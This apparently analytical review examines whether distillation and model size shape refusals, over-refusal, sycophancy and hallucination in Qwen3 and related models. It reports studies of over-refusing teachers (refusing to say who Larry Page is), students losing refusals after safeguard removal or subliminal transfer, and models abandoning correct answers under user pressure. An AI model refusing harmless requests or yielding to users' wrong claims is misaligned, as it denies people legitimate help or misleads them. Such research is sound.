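
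There is little evidence on how durable Qwen3's own refusals are. *TamperBench* (2026) measures how harmful models become after deliberate attempts to remove their safeguards, on a scale from 0 to 1. It tested the released 0.6B, 1.7B, 4B and 8B models, all of which Qwen distilled. They scored between 0.55 and 0.69, only 0.03 to 0.13 below their base models, so post-training left a little protection at every size. The results include no Qwen3 model trained with full reinforcement learning, so they can't be used to determine whether distillation made the refusals fragile.

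### A teacher that refused almost everything

A student may also copy its teacher's over-refusal. *SafeSteer* (Li, An and colleagues, 2026, a different group from the Li and colleagues cited earlier) tested an extreme case. The student was an ordinary assistant, and its teacher was a copy whose internal activity had been adjusted so that it leaned heavily toward refusing.

The teacher refused nearly all of 805 harmless requests, but its students did not. The teacher declined to say who Larry Page is, and it warned that cleaning a showerhead could be harmful.

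| Model | Harmless requests refused: original (%) | Student (%) | Teacher (%) | Attack success: original (%) | Student (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 2.2 | 4.0 | 98.4 | 2.87 | 0.91 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.4 | 2.7 | 96.5 | 4.59 | 1.48 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 2.1 | 2.2 | 100 | 5.26 | 4.06 |
| Llama-3-8B | 1.6 | 1.2 | 100 | 3.75 | 3.54 |

The choice of training prompts is probably the main reason. There were only 100, all harmful, so the student was never trained on the teacher's responses to harmless prompts.

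SafeSteer also limits what the student can copy from each answer. Before training, it identifies the 50 tokens, such as "sorry", "illegal" and "unethical", that the teacher favors most strongly compared with the original model. Training then applies a reverse KL penalty only to those tokens, so the rest of the vocabulary is not directly penalized.

The student's own abilities mattered too. It was already a finished assistant that could tell most harmful requests from harmless ones, so it could learn to refuse more firmly when a request looked harmful, even though its teacher didn't make that distinction. Li, An and colleagues say their method depends on a model that can already refuse. A base model trained the same way might learn to refuse far too much.

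Their experiments don't show how much each of these contributed. When the researchers removed the 50-token limit, mathematics and coding scores fell, most clearly for Llama-3.2-3B (from 44.9 to 41.1 on average). They don't report how often the version without the limit refused harmless requests.

The teachers' attack success on harmful requests was close to zero. The two Qwen students closed about 70% of the gap to their teachers, but Llama-3.2-3B closed only 23% and Llama-3-8B 6%. The Llama students trained with a tenth of the learning rate and changed little in either direction, so their lack of over-refusal is weak evidence that students don't inherit it. The Qwen students are much better evidence, because they took on most of the teacher's caution about harmful requests and less than 2% of its excess caution about harmless ones.

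Still, refusals of harmless requests rose from 18 to 32 of the 805 for Qwen3-4B and from 11 to 22 for Qwen2.5-7B. Some of these may not be real refusals, since the count for students includes any answer containing a phrase such as "not recommended". But the 805 requests are mostly everyday ones. Harmless requests that sound dangerous would be a harder test, and extra refusals are most likely there.

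*Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) found severe over-refusal in models distilled from a reasoning teacher. They refused 32.0% of benign prompts about ethics, compared with 0.52% for ordinary instruction-tuned models. Yet they declined only 8.15% of questions about events after their training data ended, where admitting ignorance would often have been right. These are averages over groups of models, so other differences between the groups may account for part of the gap. Still, the results fit SafeSteer's lesson that students don't inherit over-refusal as a single trait. A student can become too cautious about one kind of prompt and remain too willing to answer another, depending on what its training covered.

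### Refusals lost by accident

Distillation on unrelated tasks can weaken refusals in students that already refuse well. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) distilled aligned students on benign tasks. Across model families, the students improved at the tasks but complied with more harmful requests. The choice of prompt template, the fixed text that surrounds each request during training, made this effect worse. All the experiments trained only a small set of added weights, so the size of the effect might differ when a developer trains the whole model, as is usual for a released family.

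Distillation meant to improve safety can reduce it. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026), students trained on a safe teacher's answers became easier to jailbreak. The paper also cites concurrent work in which copying a teacher's probabilities damaged safety about 50% more than copying its text alone. This seems to conflict with Shang and colleagues' results, in which the best student learned from its teacher's probabilities. The most likely explanation is that the prompts and teachers differed. Shang and colleagues used prompts from the same data that had made their teacher safe.

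*Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) aligned students using several reasoning models as teachers and found that the safety gap between teacher and student didn't correlate with the teacher's size or capability. Students of smaller teachers did lose more general usefulness. If Qwen's flagship taught some of the small models and the 32B taught others, there is no strong reason to expect the flagship's students to be safer.

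Shubham, Vyas and colleagues (2026), in *Repairing the Trustworthiness of Distilled Language Models*, start from the premise that a student can match its teacher in general performance while losing truthfulness or ethical judgment. They don't measure refusal, and they report no scores for the teachers, so they don't establish how much the students lost in distillation. They do show how easily a released student can change.

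Their repair needs pairs of good and bad answers, but not the original distillation data. It moves the model's weights toward the good answers in one step, avoiding directions that would alter its predictions on ordinary text. The truthfulness score measures how strongly a model favors false answers over true ones, so lower is better. Three students distilled during pretraining from a 1.8-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 5.57 at 200 million parameters, 5.41 at 500 million and 5.25 at 1.2 billion. Applying the repair once lowered the smallest model's score to 5.27, about as much as a sixfold increase in size did. Comparing the repaired 200M model with the unrepaired 1.2B model would therefore show almost no trend with size.

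### Weakened refusals in harmless answers

A student may even pick up a teacher's weakness from answers that contain no trace of it. Cloud and colleagues (2025) named this subliminal learning. *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* (König, Kazmi and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of a teacher's loss of a safeguard passes to the student.

They weakened the refusals of two 7-billion-parameter assistants, Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, to five different degrees. Each weakened teacher answered about 1,000 harmless prompts, and a student of the same model and size trained on those answers. A control student trained on the unweakened teacher's answers to the same prompts. König and colleagues then gave every model 100 harmful requests and calculated

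transfer ratio = (student's attack success − control student's) / (weakened teacher's attack success − original teacher's)

A ratio of 0 means the student inherited none of the teacher's weakness, and 1 means it inherited all of it. For the most heavily weakened Qwen2.5 teacher, the ratio was (60 − 6) / (92 − 4) = 0.61.

Qwen2.5's students grew steadily worse with their teacher, complying with 25% of harmful requests when the teacher complied with 59%, and with 60% when it complied with 92%. Llama-2's students changed less at first. When the teacher complied with 45% of requests, the student complied with only 5%, close to the control student's 2%. When the teacher reached 94%, the student's rate rose to 25%. The ratio at the highest level was 0.32.

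Each rate is based on only 100 requests and could be off by about 10 points, but the largest effects are well outside that range. A bigger limitation is that König and colleagues didn't test teachers that had been disturbed in some unrelated way. Answers from any damaged teacher might weaken a student's refusals, so the results don't establish that the students inherited this particular weakness.

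If the result holds, the students' refusals could have moved toward those of their teachers even if Qwen's prompts included no harmful requests. It is unknown whether this happens between models of different sizes. Earlier work suggests that subliminal learning may fail when teacher and student have very different base models. Qwen3's 32B and 4B models share a general design and pretraining data, but Qwen pretrained them separately.

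### Refusal rates across the Qwen3 sizes

The most complete refusal measurements across Qwen3 concern off-topic questions, not harmful ones. *OffTopicEval* (Lei, Gumma and colleagues, 2025) turned each model into 21 assistants with narrow jobs, such as helping a bank's customers. Each assistant had written instructions on which questions to answer and which to refuse. The researchers asked on-topic questions, plain off-topic ones, and off-topic ones disguised as part of the job.

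The 4B, 30B-A3B and 235B-A22B models in this test are later, revised releases with "2507" in their names, so Qwen3's published recipes may not apply to them. The figures below are for English.

| Qwen3 model | Recipe | Off-topic refused, non-thinking (%) | Off-topic refused, thinking (%) | Disguised off-topic refused, non-thinking (%) | On-topic answered, non-thinking (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
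| 0.6B | Distilled | 36.7 | 9.9 | 2.2 | 73.8 |
| 1.7B | Distilled | 18.5 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 81.6 |
| 4B | Later release | 59.6 | 92.1 | 9.1 | 98.5 |
| 8B | Distilled | 99.0 | 47.7 | 46.0 | 87.5 |
| 14B | Distilled | 98.6 | 60.5 | 16.4 | 95.9 |
| 30B-A3B | Later release | 81.9 | 99.5 | 24.0 | 84.6 |
| 32B | Full RL | 96.5 | 37.9 | 17.5 | 96.3 |
| 235B-A22B | Later release | 99.3 | – | 28.7 | 99.1 |

Lei and colleagues conclude that scaling generally helps, though not at every step. Part of that conclusion holds despite the difference in training recipes. In non-thinking mode, refusal of plain off-topic questions rises from 18.5% at 1.7B to 99.0% at 8B. Qwen distilled both models, so the split between distillation and full reinforcement learning can't explain the increase. The two smallest models also refused about a fifth or a quarter of the questions they should have answered, so their problem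 was telling the two kinds of question apart rather than being too permissive.

The trend is much less clear between 14B and 32B, where the recipe changes. Both models are near the maximum in non-thinking mode, but thinking mode leaves more room for a difference. There, a straight line through the four distilled models (against the logarithm of size) predicts that the 32B would refuse about 71% of plain off-topic questions, but it refused 37.9%. This could mean that full reinforcement learning made the model worse at refusing such questions.

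It would be premature to attribute the gap between the 14B and the 32B to their different post-training recipes. The gap is 23 points in English, but 9 in Hindi and 5 in Chinese. The 8B and the 14B also share the same published distillation recipe, yet in non-thinking mode the 8B refused 46.0% of the disguised questions and the 14B refused 16.4%. Evidently, something other than a difference in recipe can move these scores by about 30 points.

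Including the later releases could be even more misleading. In thinking mode, the newer 4B refused 92.1% of plain off-topic questions, nearly twice as many as the original 8B and more than twice as many as the 32B. Much of that variation could come from changes Qwen made in training.

*You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) compares how models word their refusals. Qwen3-8B expressed apology or regret in 14% of refusals and Qwen3-32B in 61%. Across all the wording features studied, the two differed by 8.7 points on average, while the 8B and 70B Llama models differed by 2.4. The difference in post-training recipe is a plausible cause. But if the 32B was the 8B's teacher, distillation did not transfer even the wording of its refusals. The teacher may instead have been the flagship model, whose refusals might be worded more like the 8B's.

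*Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) reports how many toxic requests from one set each Qwen3.5 model both recognized as harmful and refused. The number rises from 445 at 0.8B to 596 at 2B and then levels off, with 619 at 4B, 620 at 9B and 623 at 27B. The jump from 0.8B to 2B could reflect an undisclosed difference in training recipe as well as size.

None of these studies controls for the training recipe. They compare Qwen's released models, and Qwen did not release any Qwen3 size in both a distilled version and one trained with full reinforcement learning.

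*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) avoids part of this problem by giving Qwen3 models of 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters the same additional safety training. The safety trend across these sizes was either steep or almost flat, depending on the training method. With a standard form of preference training, harmful answers to unfamiliar kinds of prompts became much more common as the models got larger. With a method that introduces the training examples in stages, the rate stayed between 2% and 8% at all three sizes. The staged method's rate was lower by 1.6 percentage points at 1.7B, 13 at 4B and 29 at 8B. The researchers ran each experiment only once, so the exact figures are uncertain, but a 29-point gap is hard to attribute to chance.

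## Sycophancy trends that mix model size with training recipe

Some studies have found that sycophancy rises with model size, others that it falls, and others that size explains little of it. They disagree partly because they test different behaviors. Much of the remaining disagreement could come from the choice of models, because most of these comparisons change the developer, the generation or the training recipe along with the size.

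In the earliest result, from 2022, Perez and colleagues found that larger models more often repeated a user's preferred answer, as *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) recounts. *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (2023) reported the same for Google's PaLM models. On Perez's tests, which ask for opinions on topics such as politics and philosophy, sycophancy rose by 19.8% from the 8B to the 62B model and by another 10.0% from 62B to 540B.

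These PaLM models were base models, so a difference in post-training can't explain the rise in sycophancy. Instruction tuning made models of every size more sycophantic. But according to Yao and colleagues, a writer known as nostalgebraist reran one of Perez's tests on OpenAI's base models in 2023 and found little or no sycophancy.

Opinion questions often have no right answer, so agreeing with the user doesn't make a model less accurate. A larger model might agree more often because it is better at working out what the user thinks. Recent studies mostly use factual questions, where adopting a wrong suggestion is clearly a mistake. Early evidence on these questions also gave no sign that larger models are less sycophantic. *From Yes-Men to Truth-Tellers* (2024) challenged models' answers and found that sycophancy didn't fall with size in the Llama-2 family and rose with size in the Qwen family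 of the time.

### A fall with size on factual questions

Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026), in *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, found the opposite trend. They asked 14 models 42,608 short factual questions, first alone and then with a suggested answer. In a typical prompt, the user says "I think the answer is X" and asks what the model thinks. They worded the suggestion in 21 ways, each with a right answer and with a wrong one.

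They then calculated four separate flip rates. The averages below cover all 14 models and give equal weight to each of nine topics.

| Rate | Model's answer without a suggestion | User's suggestion | Model's answer with the suggestion | Average (%) | Trend with size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Right | Wrong | Wrong | 19.5 | Falls |
| Regression | Right | Right | Wrong | 4.5 | Falls |
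| Correction | Wrong | Right | Right | 52.8 | Rises in most families |
| Self-correction | Wrong | Wrong | Right | 9.6 | No consistent trend |

Each rate counts only the questions that the model first answered correctly, or only those it first answered incorrectly. This raises the measured sycophancy of large models relative to small ones, because large models answer more of the difficult questions correctly, and models give up those answers most easily. The average sycophancy rate was 12.2% on the easiest questions and 43.8% on the hardest. Suppose two models both yield at these rates, but one is right only on the easiest questions while the other gets a fifth of its right answers from the hardest. The first would score 12.2% and the second 18.5%. Seo and colleagues still found that sycophancy fell with size, so the true fall may be somewhat steeper.

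The correction rate varied across families much more than the other three rates. It measures how often a model accepts a correct answer from the user after getting the question wrong, so a higher rate is better. A low sycophancy rate is much less impressive if the correction rate is also low, because a model could achieve both by ignoring users. Differences between families can come from pretraining or architecture as well as post-training, but they show that model size is a poor predictor of the correction rate.

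None of the four families with several sizes in the study is known to mix distilled models with models trained by full reinforcement learning. Qwen distilled both Qwen3 models, the 4B and the 30B-A3B, in the original release. The three Ministral 3 models share one published recipe, which also uses a larger teacher. Google describes Gemma 4's training without distinguishing between sizes. The Llama 3 series is more of a problem because its 1B and 3B models come from release 3.2, its 8B from 3.1 and its 70B from 3.3. Every model above 31B total parameters is also Meta's, so the upper end of the trend depends on a single developer.

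The Qwen3 and Ministral 3 results also suggest that distillation alone doesn't determine how easily a user can sway a model. Both families were distilled from larger teachers, but whether the user's suggestion was right or wrong made the most difference to how well the Qwen3 models kept their original answers, and the least difference for the Ministral models. The teachers, the data and the later preference training all differed, and any of these could matter more than whether a model was distilled.

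Changing a few words of the prompt also had a large effect. When the user wrote "we think" and asked what "we" think the answer is, accuracy under wrong suggestions fell to 28%, 29 points below accuracy without a suggestion. The next most damaging wording, which credited the suggestion to an expert, lowered accuracy by 16 points. Seo and colleagues note that the "we" wording may turn the task into continuing a scenario. Even so, sycophancy measurements from studies with different prompts could easily differ by more than those of neighboring model sizes.

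### Five Qwen models from three generations

Liu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Perturbation Probing*, report that resistance to sycophancy in Qwen models grows roughly with the logarithm of model size. They measured it with leading questions, such as whether the capital of France is London.

Before a model writes its first token, it gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score, called a logit. Liu and colleagues subtract the logit of "Yes" from the logit of "No", so a positive result means the model leans toward disagreeing with the user. They measure resistance by "gap separation", which they don't define. It is most likely the result for false premises minus the result for true ones. If "No" leads by 8 when the premise is false and "Yes" leads by 5 when it is true, the gap separation is 13. On this reading, a higher score means the model distinguishes false premises from true ones more sharply.

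| Model | Generation | Gap separation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B | Qwen3.5 | 2.59 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | Qwen3.5 | 6.42 |
| Qwen3-4B | Qwen3 | 13.09 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5 | 13.72 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Qwen2.5 | 19.34 |

The two 4B models' scores differ by 6.67, while going from 7B to 14B within Qwen2.5 adds only 5.62. A change of generation can therefore affect the score more than doubling the size does.

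The older models in this table also tend to be larger, so a single trend line partly reflects differences between generations. A line through all five scores rises by 5.8 for each doubling in size. Within a generation, each doubling adds 3.83 in Qwen3.5 and 5.62 in Qwen2.5, an average of 4.7. Mixing the generations therefore seems to exaggerate the effect of size by roughly a quarter, but most of the trend remains. This estimate is rough because it rests on only two pairs of models and has no error bars.

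The two 4B models differ in pretraining and architecture as well as post-training, so comparing them doesn't show what caused the difference in sycophancy. Liu and colleagues label the three generations by their RLHF, but Qwen3-4B learned its behavior by distillation and had no RLHF of its own. Qwen hasn't disclosed whether Qwen3.5-4B had a teacher. The comparison is therefore good evidence that something other than size matters, but it can't separate the effect of distillation from that of reinforcement learning.

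Liu and colleagues argue that the recipe, rather than size, determines how a model carries out these behaviors internally. They compared the last layer's contribution to the yes-or-no decision with that of the earlier layers. The ratio was similar for the two Qwen3.5 models (0.34 and 0.32), as their argument predicts. But Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B, which also belong to a single generation, had ratios of 1.06 and 0.23, the largest difference in the table.

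A bigger concern is that gap separation poorly predicts how the models behave. Qwen3-4B's gap separation is five times Qwen3.5-2B's. Yet when Liu and colleagues gave both models 200 false premises based on TruthfulQA, the 4B corrected 49% and the 2B 52%. When a user challenged a correct answer and suggested a wrong one, the 4B gave in on 60% of questions and the 2B on 36.7%. That test had only 30 questions, so the 2B may not be more resistant, but neither result reflects the 4B's large advantage in gap separation.

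An experiment on the 2B model suggests why the measures diverge. When Liu and colleagues switched off 20 of its neurons, it stopped giving in to challenges altogether. But switching off just 10 of them was enough to stop it correcting any of the 200 false premises. The researchers conclude that the same neurons make the model doubt a stated claim, whether the claim is the user's false premise or the model's own correct answer. Training that strengthened this tendency could improve a model's score on leading questions while making it more likely to give in when challenged.

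Differences in sycophancy between model generations or sizes could plausibly come from the amount of preference training. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) varied the number of preference pairs in a model's training. Sycophancy grew with the number of pairs, and it took at least 75,000 to reach the level of the fully trained model. Removing over 70% of the full dataset made no difference. If a developer trained a small model on 10,000 pairs and a large one on 100,000, the large one could become more sycophantic for that reason alone. The same gap would matter much less if both models trained on more than 75,000 pairs.

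### Two Qwen students of DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek distilled DeepSeek-R1 into several much smaller models. Two of them, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, started from Qwen2.5-Math models. Because they share a teacher and a family of base models, they are a better-matched pair than most in the sycophancy literature.

In *Sycophantic Anchors*, Duszenko (2026) looked for the sentences in a model's written reasoning that commit it to a user's wrong answer. The test conversations put emotional pressure on the model. In one, the user says that a tsunami destroyed their grandmother's village, then asks a science question about tectonic plates and suggests a wrong answer involving tidal waves. Duszenko used only questions that the model usually answered correctly without pressure.

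The method has three steps:

1. Cut the reasoning off just before a given sentence, and have the model finish it 20 times. Then do the same with the cut just after that sentence.
2. If including the sentence lowers the share of correct final answers by at least 50 percentage points, call it a sycophantic anchor. If it raises the share by that much, call it a correct anchor. Most other sentences are neutral.
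3. Train a simple classifier, called a probe, to recognize each kind of anchor from the model's internal activity.

Asymmetry is the probe's accuracy at telling sycophantic anchors from neutral sentences, minus its accuracy at telling correct anchors from neutral ones.

| Model | Training | Sycophantic vs. neutral (%) | Correct vs. neutral (%) | Asymmetry (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | 76.9 | 70.6 | 6.3 |
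| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | 73.2 | 70.1 | 3.1 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | 77.5 | 64.0 | 13.5 |
| Falcon-H1R-7B | Reinforcement learning | 75.5 | 72.2 | 3.3 |

(Duszenko's discussion gives 3.3 points for the Qwen 7B, but that is Falcon's figure. The accuracies give 3.1.)

Asymmetry measures how recognizable the moment of giving in is inside the model, not how often the model gives in. A model could have a high asymmetry even if it gave in only once in a thousand conversations. The smaller student's higher asymmetry therefore doesn't mean that it is more sycophantic.

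Duszenko had expected larger models to show more asymmetry and suggests that the reversal in the Qwen pair reflects how faithfully each student copied DeepSeek-R1, which could depend on the student's capacity. This is plausible, but Duszenko didn't test it. A test would need to measure how closely each student matches the teacher and whether the closer match has an asymmetry nearer the teacher's. Training a 1.5B and a 7B model without a teacher would also help, since the reversal might appear in them too.

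The reversal may not be real. Accuracy varied by 0.5 to 1.4 points between repeated runs of the probes. If those variations are independent, the 3.2-point difference between the two students has an uncertainty of about 2 points.

The other two models make it even harder to isolate the effect of distillation. The Llama student had the same teacher as the Qwen 7B and is nearly the same size, but its asymmetry is 10.4 points higher, so the base model probably matters a lot. Falcon, trained with reinforcement learning, almost exactly matches the distilled Qwen 7B. But Falcon also has a different architecture, which may keep the probes from detecting some of the relevant activity, so the match isn't good evidence that the two training methods have the same effect. Duszenko leaves the comparison between distillation and reinforcement learning to future work.

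### A correlation of −0.96 from six developers' models

In *SycoPhantasy* (Shah, Mishra and Silpasuwanchai, 2026), larger models were sycophantic less often, with a correlation of −0.96 between the sycophancy rate and the logarithm of model size. Shah and colleagues had six vision-language models, which take in both images and text, rate how well 173,810 computer-generated portraits matched written descriptions of fantasy characters. They counted a rating as sycophantic if the model gave at least 70 out of 100 while its explanation mentioned less than 30% of the details in the description, weighted by how distinctive they were.

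| Model | Developer | Parameters | Sycophantic ratings (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2-VL | LiquidAI | 450M | 22.28 |
| Gemma-3 | Google DeepMind | 4B | 11.09 |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | Microsoft | 4.2B | 12.01 |
| Qwen2-VL | Alibaba | 7B | 10.47 |
| LLaVA-1.6 | University of Wisconsin and Microsoft | 7B | 5.98 |
| MiniCPM-V-4.5 | OpenBMB | 8B | 8.45 |

Most of that correlation comes from the smallest model, LFM2-VL, which has fewer than half a billion parameters, while the other five have between 4 and 8 billion. Without it, the correlation is −0.71, and five unrelated points would produce one at least that strong nearly one time in five. The slope of the line hardly changes, so the remaining models are consistent with the trend but can't establish it.

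Each model comes from a different developer, so no two are known to share a training recipe. The two 7B models differ by 4.5 points, more than the 3.5 points the fitted line predicts between a 4B and an 8B model. LFM2-VL's high rate could come from its size, from LiquidAI's training, or from both. The correlation coefficient would be equally high in each case, because it measures only how closely the points follow a line.

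This is also an unusual definition of sycophancy, because the prompt contains no user opinion to agree with. A small model that gives generous ratings and writes poor explanations would look sycophantic under this definition, even if it never gave in to a user.

*SyPS* (2026), which included more models in the middle of the size range, measured how sensitive models are to social cues in a prompt. The largest, Llama-3.3-70B, was the least sensitive, but models between 7B and 14B varied widely. *SyPS* concludes that size alone doesn't determine sensitivity, and that model family and training probably matter too.

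### How knowledge protects against sycophancy

There is still good reason to expect model size itself to affect sycophancy. Larger models have learned more facts, and a model that hasn't learned the answer has no basis for rejecting a user's suggestion.

This fits Yao and colleagues' point that a model switches to the user's answer only when the user's claim outweighs the lead of the model's own answer. They measure the lead as ln(p/q), where p is the probability the model gives its own answer and q is the probability it gives the user's. Suppose a claim reduces the lead by 2. A model that gave the right answer a probability of 0.90 and the user's answer 0.05 had a lead of ln(0.90/0.05) ≈ 2.9, so it keeps its answer. A model that gave them 0.60 and 0.30 had a lead of only ln(0.60/0.30) ≈ 0.7, so it switches.

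The best evidence for this mechanism comes from comparing questions within a single model, which holds size and recipe fixed. Yao and colleagues sorted each model's correct answers into five groups by the size of their lead. A suggestion in the prompt reduced the lead by similar amounts across the groups, differing by a factor of two or three at most, but the share of answers that flipped fell steeply as the lead grew. Seo and colleagues' results by question difficulty also support the mechanism. They found a correlation of −0.73 between accuracy and sycophancy across their 14 models too, although differences in training could explain part of that.

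It is less clear that larger models have larger leads. Yao and colleagues extended their tests to Llama-3.1 at 70B and Qwen2.5 at 14B, 32B and 72B, and found that size added little to the leads of base models. Post-training had a much larger effect. In the 7B and 8B models, it multiplied the typical lead by 2 to 20, while accuracy on most tests changed by only a few points. A developer's recipe can therefore make a model look less sycophantic by making it more confident in its answers, including the wrong ones, without making it much more accurate.

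These results are compatible with the fall that Seo and colleagues found, since their trends were strongest between 1B and 10B and leveled off above that, while Yao and colleagues' models start at 7B. Knowledge may protect small models more and more as they grow, then stop making much difference. If so, the distilled Qwen3 models from 0.6B to 8B would be good for testing this, because they share a published recipe. The correction rate also rises with size in most families. Larger models in these families accept more of the right suggestions and reject more of the wrong ones, which suggests that they are not just more resistant to suggestions in general.

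But knowledge does much less to prevent sycophancy once a conversation is under way. In both families that *From Yes-Men to Truth-Tellers* compared across sizes, the larger models were more accurate before being challenged but no less sycophantic afterward. Yao and colleagues found a similar weakness when they moved the sentence "I think the answer is X" from the original question to a reply. The share of the post-trained models' correct answers that it overturned rose from between 12% and 52% to between 61% and 100%.

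At that point, the lead still helped more with some recipes than with others. The OLMo-2 assistant gave up all of its most confident answers, and the Llama-3.1 and Mistral assistants gave up nearly all of theirs, but the Qwen2.5 assistant gave up only about a quarter. All four have 7 or 8 billion parameters, so size can't explain why knowledge protected most of Qwen2.5's answers but few or none of the others'.

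## A hallucination trend measured on Qwen3, OLMo 3 and Llama 3

In *Reliability Scales Inversely*, Chakrabarti (2026) found that larger models hallucinate less at the start of an answer, as one would expect because they know more facts, but argues that their answers then get worse faster. The July study tested all six dense Qwen3 models, two OLMo models and three Llama models, and Chakrabarti attributes the trend to size. Five of the six Qwen3 models are distilled and the largest had full reinforcement learning, so the trend could partly reflect the training recipe.

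### A starting rate and a relative rise

Chakrabarti had the models write long factual answers for three benchmarks. FActScore consists of requests for biographies, LongFact++ covers a wide range of topics, and WildHallucinations covers things people mentioned in real chatbot conversations. None of the models used a thinking mode. Claude split each answer into claims and labeled them as supported or unsupported, and no human checked the labels. For the labeling, Claude used web search on the first two benchmarks and a fixed set of web pages on the third.

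For each model, Chakrabarti then fitted a curve to the labels:

ln( P(supported) / P(unsupported) ) = β₀ + β₁ · position + u

Position runs from 0 at the start of an answer to 1 at the end, and u allows for some answers being harder than others. The curve gives a hallucination rate (the share of claims that are unsupported) at each end of an answer. Chakrabarti reports the rate at the start, and the relative rise by the end:

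relative rise = (end rate − start rate) / start rate

On LongFact++, for example, Qwen3-32B's rate starts at 11.1% and rises by a relative 152.8%, to about 28% (11.1 × 2.528). The end rates below are new calculations made the same way from Chakrabarti's figures.

| Qwen3 model | LongFact++: start (%) | Relative rise (%) | End (%) | FActScore: start (%) | Relative rise (%) | End (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
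| 0.6B | 63.0 | 13.9 | 72 | 97.0 | 1.6 | 99 |
| 1.7B | 38.3 | 48.5 | 57 | 90.1 | 5.8 | 95 |
| 4B | 26.5 | 86.6 | 49 | 66.5 | 38.7 | 92 |
| 8B | 21.2 | 96.6 | 42 | 42.4 | 63.2 | 69 |
| 14B | 18.7 | 82.1 | 34 | 15.8 | 127.2 | 36 |
| 32B | 11.1 | 152.8 | 28 | 13.8 | 229.6 | 45 |

On both benchmarks, the starting rate falls with every increase in model size, while the relative rise grows at almost every step. WildHallucinations shows a similar but less regular pattern. Some estimates are very uncertain. For instance, the 32B model's relative rise on FActScore has a margin of about 79 points either way.

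### Larger models still hallucinate less at the end

On LongFact++, the larger models hallucinate less at both the start and the end of an answer. On FActScore, the 32B hallucinates more at the end than the 14B, but far less than the four smaller models. These end rates don't support Chakrabarti's claim, at the start of the abstract, that bigger language models are less reliable in the ordinary sense of the term.

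The relative rise is also a misleading way to compare sizes because its maximum depends on the starting rate. A rate that starts at 97% can rise by at most 3%. Chakrabarti reports that degradation grows up to 39-fold with scale, based on relative rises on FActScore of 5.8% for the 1.7B model and 229.6% for the 32B. But the 1.7B started at 90.1%, so its largest possible relative rise was 11%, compared with 625% for the 32B.

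The fitted curve also gives an odds multiplier, which doesn't have this ceiling. It is the factor by which the odds of an unsupported claim grow between the start and the end of an answer. From the smallest Qwen3 model to the largest, the multiplier is 1.5, 2.1, 2.7, 2.7, 2.2 and 3.1 on LongFact++, and 2.1, 2.3, 5.9, 3.1, 3.0 and 5.2 on FActScore. Most of the increase across model sizes happens by 4B, with no steady trend after that. Between 4B and 14B on FActScore, the multiplier halves even though the relative rise more than triples.

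Chakrabarti argues that the trend is not an artifact of the low starting rates, because position has a significant effect in 20 of the 22 fits on these two benchmarks. This is good evidence that answers get worse as they go on at nearly every size, but it doesn't show that they get worse faster in larger models.

The same problem affects a second finding, that one hallucination makes the next more likely. Chakrabarti measured this in answers that contained both supported and unsupported claims. The 0.6B model's next claim was 1.08 times as likely to be unsupported after an unsupported claim as after a supported one. The ratio rose to 1.40 at 1.7B, 1.54 at 4B and 1.71 at 8B. But the difference in percentage points was 6 at 0.6B, 20 at 1.7B, and 21 at both 4B and 8B. All four models are distilled, so the split in Qwen's recipe can't explain this trend. However, most of the ratio's growth above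 1.7B comes from a fall in the baseline, which is the rate of unsupported claims after supported ones.

### A fixed architecture does not mean a fixed recipe

Chakrabarti says the trends within a family can be attributed to size because the architecture is held fixed. Fixing the architecture removes one possible confounder, but models with the same architecture can still differ in their training. Qwen3's training recipe changes between 14B and 32B, and post-training clearly affected hallucination in Qwen's own tests of the 32B model.

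One check is to leave out the 32B model and see whether the trend remains. The table shows the share of claims in whole answers that are supported, so higher is better. The slopes and the prediction are new calculations from straight lines fitted to that share against the logarithm of model size.

| Supported claims (%) | LongFact++ | FActScore | WildHallucinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 65.0 | 47.5 | 35.8 |
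| Qwen3-14B | 68.7 | 67.2 | 42.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 75.2 | 65.1 | 37.1 |
| Gain per tenfold increase in size, all six models | 21.4 | 38.8 | 13.1 |
| Gain per tenfold increase, without the 32B | 22.8 | 42.6 | 17.7 |
| Prediction for the 32B from the other five | 78.6 | 74.5 | 48.3 |

The scores show no consistent jump between 14B and 32B, where the recipe changes. They rise on one benchmark and fall on the other two. The improvement with size is clear among the five distilled models alone, and adding the 32B slightly weakens it.

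The 32B falls short of the prediction on all three benchmarks, by 3, 9 and 11 points. This could mean that full reinforcement learning made the model less factual than distillation would have. But the gains could also level off at larger sizes, which a straight-line prediction doesn't account for. The FActScore and WildHallucinations results are fairly noisy because they cover only 64 and 48 topics.

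The relative rise gives a different picture, because it increases from 14B to 32B on every benchmark.

| Relative rise (%) | LongFact++ | FActScore | WildHallucinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 82.1 | 127.2 | 31.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 152.8 | 229.6 | 89.7 |
| Increase per tenfold increase in size, all six models | 70 | 127 | 41 |
| Increase per tenfold increase, without the 32B | 57 | 86 | 31 |

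Without the 32B model, between two thirds and four fifths of the slope remains, so most of the upward trend appears at sizes below the recipe change. The jump at the change is still large enough to take seriously. The results are consistent with full reinforcement learning making answers deteriorate faster.

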